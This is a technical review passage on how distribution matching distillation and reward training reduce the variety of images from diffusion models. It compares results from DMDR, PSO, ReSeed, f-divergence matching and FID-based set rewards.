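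## Effects on the variety of images

In the votes described above, people compared one picture or video with another, so the votes can't show whether a generator answers a prompt with the same good picture every time. An average reward can't show this either. A distribution matching loss compares the student's whole output distribution with the teacher's, but it may not prevent such sameness. It usually minimises reverse KL, which only lightly penalises the student for leaving out kinds of images that the teacher produces.

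### Why reverse KL tolerates omission

Suppose a teacher makes two separate kinds of picture for a prompt, close-ups and wide views, each half the time. A student makes only close-ups, with the same distribution as the teacher's close-ups. Reverse KL averages over the student's pictures, each of which is twice as probable under the student as under the teacher, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL averages over the teacher's pictures, half of which are wide views that the student never makes, so the divergence is infinite. If the student instead makes a wide view once in a million pictures, forward KL is about 6.2, while reverse KL is still about 0.69.

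The earlier rule for choosing between two imperfect students still applies when a reward is added. Dropping wide views loses 0.69λ and gains half the difference in reward between close-ups and wide views. A student that can make either both kinds equally or only close-ups should therefore drop wide views once the reward for close-ups is 1.4λ higher. At λ = 0.02, that is a difference of 0.028 on HPSv2.1. The best possible student would still make wide views 20% of the time at that difference, but a few-step student may not be able to match it.

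Once a kind of picture has disappeared, reverse KL gives no gradient to bring it back, as *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), a paper on video generators, also points out. Adding enough noise can restore some of that gradient. Suppose close-ups lie at −1 and wide views at 1, with very little spread, and the student makes only close-ups. At noise level t = 0.1, a noisy close-up looks nothing like a noisy wide view, so the teacher and the tracking network both predict −1. At t = 0.5, the teacher gives a 12% chance that a typical noisy close-up was a wide view, so it predicts −0.76 while the tracking network still predicts −1, and the update pulls the student towards wide views. But a picture halfway between the two is improbable under the teacher, and at light noise the teacher pulls it back to the nearer kind, so the student may never reach wide views.

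### DMDR's one-step students on ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues tested variety by distilling SiT, a generator trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, into one-step students. Their reward, based on the image-recognition network DINOv2, was high when a picture was easy to classify correctly. They trained all five students with the matching loss.

| Guidance | Reward | FID | Recall | Precision | Inception score |
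|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 2.13 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 232 |
| 1.5 | no | 5.20 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 387 |
| 4 | no | 15.70 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 454 |
| none | yes | 6.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 416 |
| 1.5 | yes | 13.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 494 |

Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall close to real ones in a recognition network's feature space, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall close to generated ones. A generator that made one perfect photograph per class would have a precision of 1 and a recall near 0. The Inception score is high when a classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. It is therefore similar to the training reward and barely measures variety within a class.

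FID fits a bell curve to the features of each set of pictures and measures how far apart the two curves are. For a single feature, the distance is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

so FID can rise because the generated pictures vary too little, even if each of them is good. That fits the reward's effect here. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.90 while recall fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and FID more than tripled. The student made more convincing pictures of fewer kinds.

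Guidance also lowered recall, and its effect added to that of the reward. A guidance scale of 1.5 alone lowered recall by 0.16, the reward alone lowered it by 0.24, and the two together lowered it by 0.40. At a scale of 4, the student covered only 11% of the real images, and precision was slightly lower than at 1.5.

The table shows that a reward can reduce the variety of images even when training includes a matching loss. It doesn't show whether the loss slowed the reduction, because no row covers training with the reward but without distillation.

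### Variety in text-to-image students

In a second, more relevant test, Jiang and colleagues measured LPIPS for several versions of SD3-Medium. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to compute the distance between pictures, and a higher value means more varied pictures.

| Version | Distilled | Reward training | HPS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no | none | 28.40 | 0.684 |
| DMD | yes | none | 28.02 | 0.566 |
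| DMD2 | yes | none | 27.37 | 0.583 |
| Original + ReFL | no | yes | 32.07 | 0.560 |
| DMD + PSO | yes | after distillation | 30.12 | 0.554 |
| DMDR | yes | with distillation | 32.11 | 0.555 |

Distillation without any reward accounts for about nine tenths of the variety that DMDR lost, and adding the reward removed the rest. On the original 50-step model, reward training alone lowered variety, as measured by LPIPS, about as much as distillation did, so the two losses largely overlap.

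ReFL trains on a reward without distillation, a case missing from the ImageNet table. It ended with the same HPS as DMDR and marginally more variety, which gives no sign that the matching loss protects variety better than ReFL's ordinary regulariser. But the ReFL model still used 50 sampling steps, so the fairer comparison is with PSO, a preference-training method for models that are already distilled. PSO ended with the same variety as DMDR and an HPS two points lower. Joint training may therefore get more reward for the same loss of variety, although DMDR and PSO also learn from preferences in different ways.

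Variety also depends on the reward weight:

| Reward weight | HPS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.40 | 0.560 |
| 0.5 | 32.11 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 32.48 | 0.527 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced variety very little, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced variety five times as much for a smaller gain in HPS. (Another table in the paper gives different HPS values for weights of 0.1 and 1, but with those values too, the second increase lost at least three times as much variety per point of HPS gained.) The DPG-Bench score fell only from 85.30 to 85.04 between weights of 0.5 and 1, so a developer who used prompt-following to choose the weight could miss the drop in variety.

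### When the loss matters

Jiang and colleagues concede that the matching loss "cannot completely remove the inherent diversity cost" of training on a reward. They regard reduced diversity as common to distillation and preference training in general. They call DMDR's trade-off favourable and point out that developers can adjust it with the reward weight.

Lowering the reward weight closes only a small part of the LPIPS gap between the DMD student and the teacher. Even with no reward, the student has an LPIPS of 0.566, compared with the teacher's 0.684.

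Whether greater reliability is worth the loss of variety depends on the use. Someone who wants one attractive picture of a lighthouse benefits from a student that rarely fails, but someone looking for ideas may want eight different lighthouses. Suppose the composition they would have chosen appears in 10% of the teacher's pictures and 1% of the student's. The chance of getting it at least once in eight attempts is then 57% with the teacher and 8% with the student. A more specific prompt can help if the user already knows what to ask for.

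Prompts that don't specify details about people are a harder case, because a set of images can be misleading even if each image is excellent. For example, a teacher may generate doctors of many ages and ethnicities while its student generates mostly one type. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, cite fair representation as a reason to preserve variety during reward training. Images made to train other networks also need variety.

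*Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* is more optimistic and credits reward training with overcoming the collapse of variety in DMD, but its own measurements suggest the opposite. Adding the reward pulled outlying pictures towards the centre of each cluster and made the clusters tighter, as measured by DreamSim, another learned distance between pictures. Some of the outliers were distorted, and losing those is an improvement, but the measurement doesn't distinguish distorted pictures from merely unusual ones.

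### Where distillation loses variety

Most of the lost variety in the LPIPS test came from distillation, so a remedy might work best if it starts with that stage. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a four-step DMD student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its 40-step teacher in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*. The student's response to different starting noise shrank most in the first step, when the picture is almost pure noise. When they used the teacher for that part of the process and kept the student's other three steps unchanged, most of the variety returned.

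The proposed remedy, ReSeed, adds a small adapter to the first step only and trains it to match the teacher's average velocity over the same interval. ReSeed raised a measure of variety based on DINO features by 48.3%, with competitive picture quality. Because it leaves the other steps unchanged, a developer could also try it on a student trained with a reward, though the new compositions might earn lower rewards.

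Variety depends on the distillation objective as well as the number of steps. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compared DMD2 with MeanFlow, both at a guidance scale of 3.5. DMD2 lost variety late in training, while MeanFlow kept it and went on to cover more of the target distribution. *1.x-Distill* (2026) attributes much of the lost variety to strong guidance in the teacher's score, which is consistent with the ImageNet results above. It reports far more variety after switching guidance off for part of the noise range.

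### Replacing reverse KL

*One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* multiplies DMD's update by a weight that depends on the chosen divergence and on r = p/q, the picture's probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the student. Reverse KL gives every picture a weight of 1. Forward KL uses r, so a picture the student makes a quarter as often as the teacher counts 16 times as much as one it makes four times as often. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, uses r/(r + 1), which reduces that factor from 16 to 4. A discriminator, the network in adversarial training that tells real pictures from generated ones, estimates r.

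| Divergence | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | ImageNet-64 FID | ImageNet-64 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.13 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.00 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Forward KL | 1.92 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| Teacher, many steps | 1.79 | 0.63 | 2.35 | 0.68 |

The gains in recall are small, partly because reverse KL had lost little recall on these benchmarks. All the students also trained against real pictures with an adversarial loss, which may have helped preserve variety. The average is still taken over the student's own pictures, so a kind of picture that the student never makes gets no weight under any of these divergences.

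In text-to-image runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, none of which included a reward, the guidance scale affected variety more than the choice of divergence did. Variety was measured by the average similarity between images in a batch, with lower similarity meaning more variety. On COCO prompts at a guidance scale of 5, similarity was 0.67 with reverse KL and 0.65 with Jensen–Shannon. Reducing the guidance scale to 1.75 lowered these to 0.50 and 0.49. Forward KL, which should in theory preserve variety best, trained unstably at this model scale and had a worse FID than Jensen–Shannon (8.70 against 7.45).

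### Rewarding a set of pictures

Li and colleagues score sets of pictures instead of single ones, with FID as the measure:

1. The generator makes a reference set of 5,000 pictures, balanced across the ImageNet classes.
2. The program replaces 50 of them at random with new pictures of the same classes.
3. It computes the FID of the whole set against real photographs, and the 50 new pictures share the negative of that number as their reward.
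4. A policy gradient makes the better groups of 50 more likely.

The program rebuilds the reference set every ten updates to keep it current with the generator. A group of near-duplicate images makes the set less varied and raises its FID, so the group receives a lower reward.

The FID of a many-step SiT model fell from 8.30 to 5.77 over 450 updates. Training the same model on ImageReward raised FID to 34.26, and the model produced nearly identical pictures and strange rainbow patterns. Li and colleagues list no KL penalty in their settings, so the ImageReward run probably lacked this usual safeguard and might have done much better with it.

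FID was both the reward and the test, but a similar distance based on DINOv2 features also improved, from 230 to 165. The evidence on variety is mixed. Recall fell slightly, from 0.753 to 0.726, while coverage, a related measure of the share of real pictures that have a generated one nearby, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Precision rose from 0.698 to 0.729. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from better pictures, with variety roughly preserved.

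The method needs real pictures to compare against, which are easy to get for 1,000 fixed classes but much harder for open-ended prompts. Passaro and colleagues compare with the original model's pictures instead. In their text-to-image tests, this increased variety by up to 29% over KL-penalised training, at the same peak reward and with no more drift. GARDO's bonus for unusual pictures also raised variety, in one run above the original model's.

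A model's images can become more varied and still differ from its teacher's. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) includes a test of CADS, a sampling method meant to increase variety, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average distance between images rose from 0.751 to 0.777, but recall measured against the original model's output was only 0.65. The paper's reward-training method, DRIFT, increased both reward and variety on average. Measured by FID, its output was 5% to 9% closer to the original distribution than that of other fine-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but 2% to 4% further away on Stable Diffusion 1.5.
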